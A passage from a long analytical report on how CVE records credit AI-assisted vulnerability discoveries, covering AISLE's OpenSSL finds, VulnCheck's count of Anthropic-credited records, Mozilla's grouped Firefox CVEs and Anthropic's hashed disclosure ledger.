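Only two of the eight wordings include the model's version. Some put a person or company before Claude, while "Claude and Ada Logics" puts Claude first. The wording doesn't show whether Claude did more for Ada Logics, a security firm, than for "the ASF", the Apache Software Foundation.

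Some or all of the 39 credits in the top entry may be for writing the patch rather than finding the flaw. "1M context" means that the model can take in a million tokens of text at once, an unusual detail for a credit. It looks like part of the signature that Claude Code adds to code changes it has helped to write. The role field would show what each credit was for if the CNA filled it in, but the index groups names without showing roles.

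Adding up the rows could also count the same record more than once, since one record can have several credits. To get a sound total, a researcher would have to collect the CVE identifiers of the records that match each wording, remove duplicates, and read at least the doubtful ones.

CIRCL can list the same contributor twice when the name is written slightly differently. "Codex GPT-5.5" and "Codex (GPT-5.5)", for example, appear as separate contributors with one record each. This also happens to human finders, one of whom appears both as "@rayyb0t" and as the same handle followed by a web address. For people, the duplication mostly distorts rankings, but for AI tools it can also cause a search to miss records, because nobody can list in advance every way a CNA might describe a model.

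### Labels for AI

The GCVE standard *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) has almost exactly the categories that the credits field lacks, but it uses them to label records rather than credits. The label is for records in GCVE's own format, which derives from the CVE format. It gives the level of AI involvement as none, assisted, augmented or generated, and the amount of human review as none, partial or full. It also has fields for the model's name, version and provider.

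The label covers AI used to create, enrich or analyse the record, not how the flaw was found. GCVE's examples are a language model summarising a vendor's advisory and an automated system classifying a flaw's severity.

A tally that treated the label as a sign of AI discovery would be wrong in two cases. The correct label might be "assisted" if a researcher found Larkview's width bug by hand and a model summarised the advisory for the record. It would be "none" if an agent found the bug by itself and a person wrote the record.

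The design would be easy to reuse for discovery, though. A second label with the same levels could distinguish a researcher who asked a chatbot one question from an agent that worked alone, and could record that nobody had reviewed the result. GCVE's label also lets a publisher state that no AI took part, which an empty credits field can't do.

In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages CISA's work on CVE, said that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE Program, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The pilot that would let these companies assign CVE numbers to the flaws they discover is due to run for six months, after which the program will decide whether to continue, change or end it. The pilot's terms require companies to classify each weakness completely and give precise information about affected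 versions, but not to fill in the credits field or name the model.

The pilot could still make some AI discoveries easier to count, because every CVE record names the CNA that assigned its number. If an AI company assigned the number under the pilot, the record would name that company even without a credit. But software makers that are CNAs still assign the numbers for their own products, so Microsoft would handle a flaw in Windows and the kernel project would handle one in the Linux kernel. A small open-source project might choose GitHub as its CNA. All three left out credits in every record that Syed counted.

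So the pilot would mainly reveal AI discoveries in software that no CNA covers or whose maintainers don't mind who assigns the CVE number, which is not a representative sample. The program also encourages participants to look at products without a CNA and at vendors who don't respond, which would skew the sample further.

A change to the record format would go through the program's Quality Working Group. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Record Format*, the group keeps planned changes in a development version, separate from the one in use. At a public forum on AI-enabled discovery in July 2026, participants ranked the format among the areas most in need of work. But the forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) include no proposal for an AI credit field and no clear agreement on how far wider changes should go. Most of the discussion was about the flood of reports and how to check them. A proposal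 for an AI credit field is more likely to start in the small group that the board decided to set up in August, with credit as one of its subjects.

### Should an AI field be mandatory?

A missing credit can mean that a person found the flaw without AI, that an AI system found it, or that the CNA never fills in the field. A required field with a fixed set of answers, including "unknown", would distinguish these cases. It would also reduce the bias from relying on people who want to advertise their tools, and researchers would not have to guess at spellings.

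The CNA usually has to rely on the finder to say whether AI was used. Heelan willingly explained how he had used o3, so an extra question on a form would probably have recorded it. But participants at the July forum described growing distrust of AI-generated reports, and some mentioned separate queues for them. A researcher who expects a slower or more sceptical reading after ticking "AI" may well leave the box empty, and the maintainers would have no practical way to find out.

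A mandatory field could also make disputes worse. Kroah-Hartman's squabbles are about which person deserves the credit, and the field would add arguments about how much a model has to do before it counts. A researcher who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar function has used AI, and so has a company whose agents search a thousand projects overnight. If the field allowed only "yes" or "no", most records might soon be marked "yes", and it would be nearly useless for measuring what AI can do.

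Forum participants also reported that CNAs have large backlogs in checking reports and publishing records. The field wouldn't help a hospital's IT department decide what to patch first, and a CNA in a hurry would be tempted to choose "unknown" every time. An honest "unknown" is only slightly better than a blank if it covers a third of the catalogue.

The case for a mandatory field is therefore weak for now, mainly because the answers would be hard to check. Publishing existing credits would be easier and would need no new rule. GitHub could copy accepted names into its CVE records and OSV files, and Microsoft could do the same with the names on its website. The NVD would have to add a field, but Syed points out that this would not disturb the existing ones. These changes would not reveal AI use by finders who prefer not to mention it, but they would have put XBOW's name in the record of CVE-2026-21536.

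## OpenSSL: one flaw credited to two AI companies

OpenSSL is a free library that programs use to encrypt data and verify the identity of the systems they connect to. Much of the internet relies on it, and experts have examined its code for more than two decades. On 27 January 2026, the project released fixes for twelve security flaws, and the company AISLE announced that its AI system had found all of them.

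AISLE sells that system, so it has a financial interest in the claim. But OpenSSL's advisories list who reported each flaw and when, so outsiders can check most of AISLE's figures.

### Twelve out of twelve

The claim is largely correct. In its January advisory, OpenSSL (2026) lists an AISLE researcher as a reporter of each of the twelve flaws. Stanislav Fort, an AISLE co-founder, reported eight, some with colleagues, and Luigino Camastra reported the other four. OpenSSL rated one flaw high severity, one moderate and ten low.

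Only CVE-2025-11187, a missing check in the code that reads a type of key file, also has a reporter from outside AISLE. Fort, of AISLE, reported it on 11 September 2025, and Hamza, of Metadust, reported it independently on 14 October. AISLE can therefore fairly claim the original discovery.

The first version of the advisory, which OpenSSL (2026) posted at 16:20, listed only ten of the twelve flaws. A corrected version followed half an hour later.

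The advisory credits people, with "(Aisle Research)" after each name, and mentions no AI system. The evidence that AI found the flaws comes from AISLE's press release, which credits AI with discovering all twelve and the AISLE research team with validating them. Searching the credits for "AI" as a separate word would miss all twelve. A case-insensitive search for those letters anywhere in a word would catch them by accident, because "Aisle" begins with "Ai".

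OpenSSL doesn't seem to have a rule against naming AI. In June, OpenSSL (2026) credited a flaw to Thai Duong of the security firm Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". In August, OpenSSL (2026) credited two flaws to Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI", without naming a model. Casal reported a third flaw in that release four days after those two, and OpenSSL credited him for it without mentioning OpenAI. Presumably the reporters choose the wording.

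### Which year's flaws?

Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's running total: 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025, and 15 overall. The numbers look odd beside a release of twelve, but they add up:

| AISLE reported | Flaws | Year in identifier | OpenSSL published |
|---|---:|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3 | 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
| September to December 2025 | 10 | 2025 | January 2026 |
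| 8 January 2026 | 2 | 2026 | January 2026 |

The first two rows add up to 13, and the third brings the total to 15. Somebody else found the fourteenth CVE of 2025. In autumn 2025, AISLE had counted four OpenSSL vulnerabilities for the year and claimed credit for three. The January release added ten to both numbers, so OpenSSL's 2025 CVE count more than tripled after the year had ended.

Five more flaws in April 2026 brought AISLE's total to 20. A chart of all 20 by year changes a lot depending on which date it uses. Counting by the year in the CVE identifier gives 13 for 2025 and 7 for 2026 so far, while counting by publication date gives 3 and 17.

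The year in a CVE identifier is also an unreliable guide to when someone found the flaw. It matches the year of AISLE's report in all 15 cases above, but OpenSSL can take weeks to reserve an identifier. AISLE reported one of its April flaws, CVE-2026-28386, on 6 January, and OpenSSL reserved the identifier on 27 February, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28386* (2026). With the same 52-day delay, a flaw reported in mid-December could have received an identifier from the next year.

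The report date isn't the discovery date either. AISLE wrote that it found and disclosed all twelve January flaws in the "fall and winter of 2025", while OpenSSL dates two of the reports to 8 January 2026. Both are right if AISLE meant the winter that began in 2025. If AISLE found those two flaws before New Year, the year in their CVE identifiers isn't the year of discovery, and the CVE records wouldn't show this.

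### Sixty-three days apart

CVE-2026-28386 is a small bug in OpenSSL's code for AES, a standard cipher that works on 16-byte blocks. In CFB mode, a program can supply its data in pieces of any size, and OpenSSL keeps a partly used block between pieces. On some recent processors, if the next piece was too short to complete the block, the code could read up to 15 bytes past the end of the input. This was usually harmless, because the program would crash only if the input ended at the edge of a memory page and the program wasn't allowed to read the next page.

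According to OpenSSL's advisory (2026), Fort and Pavel Kohout of AISLE reported the flaw on 6 January and wrote the fix. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March, 63 days later. OpenSSL rated its severity low and published it on 7 April.

AISLE has given two versions of these events. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* repeats OpenSSL's dates. Another AISLE post says Gaynor "simultaneously" reported and fixed the flaw. If the advisory is correct, both the timing and the credit for the fix are wrong. The mistake may come from the CVE record. OpenSSL's *CVE-2026-28386* (2026) lists all three people both as reporters, without dates, and as developers of the fix, so a reader with only the record would take them for a single team.

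OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, a web page listing the flaws in that version, also joins Hamza's name to those of two AISLE researchers with an "and". So a count that relies on names alone can't distinguish a joint discovery from a duplicate one.

The public CVE list on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard doesn't help with the date, because it didn't include CVE-2026-28386 on 2 November. The only OpenSSL flaw listed then was the one credited to Duong. But OpenSSL received both reports, so its dates are probably the best anyone could have.

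It is less certain that AI found this flaw twice. Fort writes that Gaynor was "likely using Mythos" (Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model), but this is a competitor's guess. OpenSSL mentions no AI tool for either report. Still, Gaynor probably did use some version of Claude, because a VulnCheck list includes 28 Firefox flaws credited to Gaynor and six other people "using Claude from Anthropic".

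### Five plus one makes five

OpenSSL's April release fixed seven flaws. AISLE counts five as its own, and Anthropic has a credit for one:

| CVE identifier | AISLE | Anthropic | Different flaws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CVE-2026-28386 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVE-2026-28387 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CVE-2026-28388 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CVE-2026-28389 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CVE-2026-28390 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **1** | **5** |

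Adding the two companies' totals gives six, which counts one flaw twice. Putting all the identifiers in one list and deleting the repeat leaves five. In general, the number of different flaws is the sum of the two totals minus the number that appear in both.

AISLE's 20 OpenSSL flaws and the 40 Anthropic-credited CVEs in VulnCheck's list add up to 60, but the correct total is 59 because the only OpenSSL flaw in VulnCheck's list is also among AISLE's 20. An error of one in 60 is small, but it grows as more finders publish totals. CVE-2026-28389 had six separate reports, from AISLE, the security company Praetorian, Seoul National University, a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, and two individuals. If all six kept tallies, adding them up would count that flaw six times.

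Deleting repeats works only if each company publishes its CVE identifiers, because a total without them can't be corrected. The CNA must also recognise that two reports describe the same flaw and give them one identifier, as OpenSSL did here.

It also doesn't settle who should be credited with the flaw. AISLE's report of CVE-2026-28389 was the last of the six and came 45 days after the first. Its report of CVE-2026-28390 was the third of four. If credit went only to the first reporter, AISLE would have three flaws in the April release instead of five, and its total of 20 would fall to 18 at most. Fort's post mentions that others reported these two flaws, but not that some of them did so before AISLE.

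Counting AISLE's rediscoveries is reasonable because, as far as anyone can tell, AISLE found these flaws without help from the earlier reports. An independent rediscovery is as good as a first discovery for measuring what an AI system can do, but it is much less useful for measuring how much AI adds to security, because OpenSSL already knew about the flaw.

Fort warns against sweeping conclusions from a single shared find, but he thinks it fits his view that the system around a model matters more than the model. The other AISLE post goes further and treats the score of five to one as support for combining several models instead of relying on the most powerful one. The score is weak evidence for this, because the same reasoning would have given the opposite answer two months later, when Gaynor was listed as a reporter of seven flaws in OpenSSL's June release and AISLE's researchers as reporters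 of two. It is hard to conclude much from either score without knowing how long each company searched, which parts of the code it covered and what it spent.

### More searchers, more repeats

Independent reports of the same OpenSSL flaw were rare in January and common afterwards:

| OpenSSL release (2026) | Flaws | With two or more independent reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 January | 12 | 1 | 8% |
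| 7 April | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 9 June | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 25 August | 9 | 4 | 44% |

The numbers are small, and the advisories don't show how many of these reporters used AI. Still, one would expect an increase when more people search the same code with good tools. Suppose every team has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. With two teams, about 5% of the flaws found will have more than one finder. With ten equally skilled teams, the figure is about 41%.

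Real teams are not independent, which probably adds to the repeats. Many use the same few models, or models with similar training, so a bug that is easy for one team to find is likely to be easy for another.

Delays in fixing flaws also lead to more duplicate reports, because a longer queue gives other researchers more time to find a flaw before the project publishes a fix. Gaynor could report CVE-2026-28386 in March only because AISLE's fix had not yet come out. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a post for VulnCheck, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog of candidates at its early pace. He expects other researchers with AI tools to report many of the same flaws in the meantime.

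Fixing flaws reduces duplicate discoveries. For example, nobody can rediscover the twelve January flaws in an up-to-date copy of OpenSSL. If projects fixed bugs within days, duplicates might become less common even with many more searchers.

### Guessing how many flaws are left

Duplicate reports waste maintainers' time, but they could also help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many in a second catch have marks.

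Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in Larkview, the invented image library, and a second team finds 30, of which 10 were also in the first team's list. The first team found a third of the second team's flaws. If it found a third of all the flaws too, there must be 60. The two teams have found 40 different ones between them, so 20 remain. The formula is:

total flaws ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ finds in common

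For AISLE and Anthropic in OpenSSL's April release, the estimate is 5 × 1 ÷ 1, or five flaws in total and none left to find. This is too low, because the same release fixed seven. If we add the June release and count Duong's flaw as Anthropic's, AISLE has seven finds and Anthropic has nine, still with one in common. The estimate then rises to 63 flaws, of which 48 would still be hidden. With two shared flaws instead of one, it would be half as large.

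Even with larger numbers, the method needs assumptions that OpenSSL's history doesn't meet:

- The set of flaws must stay the same while both teams search. OpenSSL kept fixing flaws, including the twelve from January, and a flaw that has gone can't show up in the second team's list. This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.
- Both teams must search the same code. If one concentrated on certificates and the other on network connections, they would share few finds however few flaws there were, and the estimate would again be too high.
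- Finding a flaw must not make it more likely that the other team finds it too. In practice, some bugs are easy for every model and some are hard for all of them. The teams then share the easy ones, and the estimate comes out too low.
- Each team must publish everything it finds, including flaws that turn out to be duplicates. A team that quietly dropped its duplicates would make the code look far buggier than it is.

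The problem with easy bugs is the most troublesome because it could create false confidence. If five AI systems kept reporting the same ten flaws, OpenSSL might be nearly clean, or the systems might just as well share the same blind spots, and an attacker with a different method could still find many more flaws.

A better test would be to give two teams the same version of OpenSSL for the same few weeks and have them publish every confirmed flaw. Using very different methods, such as a language model and a fuzzer, would make the teams less likely to miss the same bugs. The result would still be closer to a minimum than a total, because the lists would not include flaws that neither method can find.

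## Counting the CVE records that name Anthropic

AISLE counted its own OpenSSL discoveries. An outsider checking a company's discoveries across all software usually has to start from the CVE records. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity did this for Anthropic in April 2026.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to the model so they could secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Garrity wanted to know which of them had CVE numbers.

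### From 75 records to one

Anthropic hadn't published a full list, so Garrity searched every CVE record for the word "anthropic" and read each match. VulnCheck published the result on 15 April:

| Records that | Number |
|---|---:|
| contain the word "Anthropic" | 75 |
| concern flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in software that connects to them | 35 |
| credit Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators | 40 |
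| describe a flaw that Anthropic has tied to Glasswing | 1 |

The 35 records are false positives. They describe flaws in products such as Claude Code, and they match because Anthropic made the software or because the software works with Anthropic's models. If Garrity had relied on the keyword search alone, he would have nearly doubled the total by counting flaws in AI products as flaws found by AI.

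False positives could also create a misleading trend. As Anthropic releases more products and more software connects to them, the number of records containing its name will probably rise even if its researchers stop looking for bugs. Searching only the credits field would remove most false positives, but somebody would still have to read the remaining records, which is easy with 75 but tedious with several thousand.

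Of the 40 remaining flaws, 28 are in Firefox and nine are in wolfSSL, an encryption library. The web server NGINX Plus, the operating system FreeBSD and OpenSSL have one each. Thirty of the 40 records were published before Anthropic announced Glasswing, but a record's date doesn't show whether Mythos Preview found the flaw. The only flaw tied to Glasswing, the one in FreeBSD, was already public on 26 March, before the announcement.

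### Five ways to write a credit

The 40 records use five wordings:

| Credit | Records | Names Claude? |
|---|---:|---|
| Seven named people "using Claude from Anthropic" | 28 | Yes |
| "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | 9 | Yes |
| "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" | 1 | Yes |
| "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" | 1 | No |
| Two AISLE researchers and "Alex Gaynor (Anthropic)" | 1 | No |

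VulnCheck's post gives Calif.io ten credits, for all nine wolfSSL flaws and the one in NGINX Plus. But the post's own list gives Calif.io only nine, because it credits one wolfSSL flaw, CVE-2026-5194, to "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic". Garrity probably assigned the wolfSSL flaws to Calif.io as a block. The mistake doesn't change the total of 40, and readers can catch it only because he published every row.

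"Using Claude" is the clearest of these wordings because it means that people found the flaw with an AI tool, though it leaves unclear how much the tool did. All 28 Firefox credits list the same seven people, so Mozilla seems to have credited the whole team for the whole batch. A ranking of individual finders would credit each of them with all 28 flaws.

The credit "In collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" is vaguer. Calif.io may have found the flaws with Claude's help, or Claude may have found them and Calif.io checked them. The second is realistic because Anthropic pays outside security professionals to check its models' reports before they go to maintainers, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Calif.io's programme is called MADBugs, short for "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs", which suggests that AI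 found the flaws, but a reader wouldn't learn this from the credit.

The credit "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" gives only a name and an employer, and a researcher at an AI company can still find a bug by hand. AI probably helped here, because Carlini's other credits mention Claude, but that is a guess about his habits. The same goes for Gaynor's credit for the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had reported first.

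A strict count of records that name an AI system would therefore be 38. None of the 40 credits includes the model's version, so a reader can't separate Mythos Preview's discoveries from those of older Claude models.

Later credits vary even more. CIRCL's index has one for a researcher at the security firm Doyensec "in collaboration with Anthropic Research" and another for the same person that adds Claude. The difference could mean that AI took part in only one of the discoveries, or that somebody left out a word. CIRCL also lists four records or advisories that credit only "Calif.io". The credit "Anthropic (automated discovery using Claude)" is much clearer, and CIRCL lists it seven times.

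### The FreeBSD flaw

CVE-2026-4747 is a 17-year-old bug in the part of FreeBSD that authenticates requests to its file server. The code copies data from an incoming packet into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that it fits. An attacker could use the overflow to take control of the machine.

The CVE record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces in full, credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" as the finder. It came out 12 days before Anthropic announced Glasswing and Mythos Preview, and it mentions neither. The connection to them comes from Carlini and his colleagues' blog post, so Garrity's last step depends on a different kind of evidence from the earlier ones. If Anthropic had not written about this flaw, his count for Glasswing would have been zero.

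Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw "fully autonomously", meaning that no human took part in either after the initial request. Other accounts divide the work differently:

- The security advisory from FreeBSD (2026) has the same credit as the CVE record.
- The commit that fixes the bug, by markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, gives Carlini as the reporter, with an Anthropic email address, and mentions no AI.
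- Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, an entry in the company's list of findings, credits Claude with the discovery and Anthropic's security team with triage.
- Carlini's original report, which Anthropic reproduces in that entry, explains that he used a language model to find the bug but validated it himself and wrote the email.

These accounts are compatible if the model found the bug alone and Carlini then checked it. He took the check seriously. He told the FreeBSD developers that he was about 99% sure but uneasy, because it seemed that somebody would have caught such a simple bug in 17 years. The flaw could reasonably be counted as an autonomous discovery, but it shouldn't be counted as one that AI found, checked and reported without human help.

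After the flaw became public, the CVE Program and CISA updated the record with links to Calif.io's attack code, which is in a folder called "MADBugs". Software that followed these links might credit Calif.io with discovering the bug, but Calif.io more likely wrote an exploit for a flaw that was already public. Carlini and colleagues mention an independent firm that exploited the flaw using Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, with human guidance.

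Even Anthropic was slow to add the flaw to its own list. Garrity noticed on 9 June that it was missing, although the entry now gives 2 June as its public release date.

### Why 271 Firefox bugs added no credits

The 28 Firefox records make up 70% of Garrity's list, but Mythos Preview probably didn't find the flaws they describe. Mozilla published 22 of the records on 24 February and six on 24 March. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 found flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, the February release. While testing that model, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs, and Mozilla confirmed all of them.

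Firefox 150 came out on 21 April, six days after VulnCheck published the count. Mozilla announced that Mythos Preview had found 271 of the security bugs fixed in that release. Mozilla's (2026) security advisory lists 43 CVEs, three of which credit the seven people using Claude.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains the gap. When outsiders report a flaw, Mozilla gives it its own CVE number. It groups the bugs that its own staff find into a few "rollup" CVEs, each of which can cover any number of bugs. Firefox 150 had three:

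| Grouped CVE | Bugs | Firefox versions affected |
|---|---:|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 | 149 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 | 149, ESR 140 and ESR 115 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 | 149 and ESR 140 |
| **Total** | **316** | |

An Extended Support Release (ESR) is a version for organisations that don't want new features every month. Mozilla seems to group bugs by the versions they affect, which suits IT departments because one update fixes every bug in a group. The number of grouped CVEs therefore depends on how many combinations of versions need fixing, so Mozilla could have published the same three whether it found ten bugs or a thousand.

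The 316 bugs include those found by Mythos Preview and others that Mozilla's staff found by hand, with fuzzers or with other models. The three CVEs credit named Mozilla employees and "the Mozilla Fuzzing Team". Mozilla ran the model itself, so it recorded these bugs as internal discoveries.

The three CVEs that credit Claude come from a separate batch that Anthropic sent a couple of months earlier. So a search for "Anthropic" in the Firefox 150 advisory would find three flaws, none of them among the 271.

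Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Before those ratings were published, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reasonably took the three credits as a sign that many of the bugs were minor or didn't qualify for a public CVE. Mozilla bases a high rating on symptoms such as memory errors, usually without building an attack. Most attacks on Firefox combine several bugs, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over a computer with that bug alone.

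Mozilla works with Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral judge of the model. But it had to fix these bugs, and it published 12 of the bug reports months earlier than usual. One describes a flaw that had been in the browser for 20 years. These reports are better evidence than a count alone, although Mozilla chose which ones to publish.

The credits also understate AI's role across the whole month. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 internally. Mozilla splits those 111 roughly into thirds: bugs Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs other AI models found, and bugs found by methods such as fuzzing. Adding the first two thirds to the 271 gives about 345 bugs found with AI, or four in five, not counting any AI help the outside reporters had.

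Firefox 150.0.1, released on 28 April, fixed more of the bugs that Mythos Preview found. Its advisory (Mozilla, 2026) has a grouped CVE that again credits only Mozilla employees and the fuzzing team. The grouped CVE in the Firefox 151 advisory (Mozilla, 2026) does the same.

The CVE Program usually advises giving each independently fixable flaw its own number, which could have turned the three groups in Firefox 150 into as many as 316 CVEs. Mozilla notes that some browser makers don't assign CVE numbers to bugs they find themselves. So the same discoveries could add zero, three, or more than 300 CVEs to the catalogue, depending on how the browser maker assigns numbers.

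### What else the search missed

Botan, an encryption library, had a flaw that could let an attacker pass off a false certificate as genuine. Anthropic claims the discovery in *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*. According to MITRE's *Botan has a certificate authentication bypass due to trust anchor confusion* (2026), GitHub published the CVE record on 7 April, eight days before VulnCheck's post. The flaw isn't among the 40, probably because GitHub leaves credits out of its CVE records, as Syed's census showed, which left no obvious place for the word "Anthropic".

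Garrity counted only discoveries by Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators, but anyone with an account can look for bugs with Claude. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) later described one such case. Naveen Sunkavally found CVE-2026-34197, a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ, and called the work "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Attackers have since used the flaw. It isn't on the April list, and probably shouldn't be, but it would belong in a count of everything Claude has helped to find.

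For that broader count, "Anthropic" is a poor search term. Five of the eight common Claude wordings in CIRCL's index don't contain the company's name. Those five account for 88 of the 160 records and advisories that use any of the eight, so a search of credits for "Anthropic" would miss more than half. Some of the 88 may be credits for patches rather than discoveries, so the number of missed discoveries could be smaller.

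A flaw can also be public without a CVE number. Anthropic's announcement highlighted a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. VulnCheck listed it as still under embargo, along with an old bug in the video software FFmpeg and a set of Linux flaws. But Anthropic wrote in the announcement that developers had patched all three examples, and at least the OpenBSD patch is easy to confirm. The patch notice from OpenBSD (2026) is dated 25 March, three weeks before VulnCheck's post, but it gives no CVE number and credits nobody. heise's *OpenBSD 7.9* (2026) reports that OpenBSD called the patch a "reliability fix", so even somebody who read the project's security fixes might have skipped it.

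### How the list has grown

Garrity kept updating the list after April, first adding a flaw in Bouncy Castle, another encryption library, which brought the total to 41. The three flaws in Firefox 150 raised the number of flaws credited to the seven people from 28 to 31. CIRCL's index also lists 31, so Mozilla has probably not used this wording for other Firefox flaws since.

An undated copy of CIRCL's index shows the broader growth. Seven of the ten most common wordings that match its search contain "Anthropic", and those seven cover 93 records and advisories. The largest group whose wording doesn't appear among the original 40 has 29 entries, which credit Alex Gaynor "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".

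The 93 isn't directly comparable with Garrity's 40. CIRCL includes advisories as well as CVE records, so it may count some flaws twice, and it lists less common wordings on later pages. But the number of public credits has probably at least doubled. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 462 CVE and GitHub advisories about five months after Glasswing's launch, according to Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

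### Little evidence, or evidence still to come?

One CVE is far short of the thousands of serious vulnerabilities claimed. Garrity concluded in April that Glasswing's publicly attributable impact was limited so far, though he expected a fuller picture once Anthropic reported on the project in the summer. Doubts remained in August, when the interviewer on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) asked Garrity where Glasswing's vulnerabilities were, since they should have been going public by then.

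Anthropic's April post attributed the shortage to the fact that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of them it instead published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Once the flaw is public, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it hasn't changed since April.

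A hash shows that Anthropic had a particular document at the time, but not that the document describes a real flaw. The post also gives hashes for only a small number of reports and exploits, not for thousands. The claim about severity rested largely on the model's own ratings. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of them. This is encouraging, but Anthropic extrapolated from those reports to all the others.

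The embargo explains much of the gap in April, when Glasswing was eight days old. But OpenBSD had already fixed its bug in public, Botan's flaw had a CVE record, and a few days later Mozilla released fixes for 271 more bugs without adding any Glasswing credits. The count of one is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview had found little. These cases don't confirm the thousands of flaws either, because most were still secret and outsiders couldn't check them.

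An embargo becomes a weaker excuse as time passes. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For flaws reported by 7 April, that period ended by 20 August. Garrity found only 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger about five months after the launch, when fewer than one in ten of the model's findings had reached a maintainer. The 135 days start only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so the rest could stay secret indefinitely without missing a deadline.

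## Anthropic's ledger: from 37,966 candidates to 230 CVE records

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic opened a public dashboard for the flaws its models find in open-source software. The site has running totals, lists of CVE numbers and GitHub advisories, and a ledger with one entry per finding. It leaves out what Glasswing's partner companies found in their own software, which Anthropic put at more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

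With the dashboard, outsiders don't have to search CVE records for Anthropic's name. But its totals count candidates, reports, patches and identifiers rather than flaws, and the company has changed some of the definitions since May.

### From candidate to CVE record

Suppose Claude examines Larkview, the invented image library:

1. Claude reports a crash or a suspected flaw. This is a candidate, and nobody has checked it.
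2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem. If it is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report.
3. The report goes to Larkview's maintainers. Anthropic also sends many findings to maintainers directly, without the outside check.
4. The maintainers may reply, release a patch, do both or do neither.
5. If the maintainers decide to publish an advisory, the flaw may get a GHSA, a CVE number or both.

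Anthropic calls the third step "disclosed". It says it has disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities, meaning that it has told the maintainers about them, usually in private. Most of the details are still secret.

### What the hashes prove

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. A new entry shows only a hash and a commitment date. After Anthropic sends the report, the entry also shows severity ratings and a discovery date. The project name and bug type appear when the disclosure window closes.

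According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash comes from a document that includes the project, the bug's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it. As with the hashes in Anthropic's April post, anyone can check the document against its hash once the document is revealed.

A match doesn't show when Anthropic found the bug, because the commitment date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the page for a finding in the FreeBSD operating system, gives a commitment date of 19 March. But the hashed document contains a creation time of 14 May, so Anthropic can't have computed that hash in March. The document also dates the discovery to the day after Anthropic sent the report to FreeBSD.

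These oddities look like careless record-keeping rather than an attempt to backdate anything. FreeBSD released its fixes on 21 April, so it had the report by then. Still, an outsider using a hash to settle who found a bug first would need a copy of the ledger from the day the hash appeared.

### The totals in May and November

The latest figures are from 2 November. The May column comes from a copy of the original page, which Anthropic has since overwritten:

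| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| **Total reported** | **1,596** | **5,087** |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Last row in May: security advisories published | 88 | – |
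| Last row in November: CVEs and GHSAs assigned | – | 733 |

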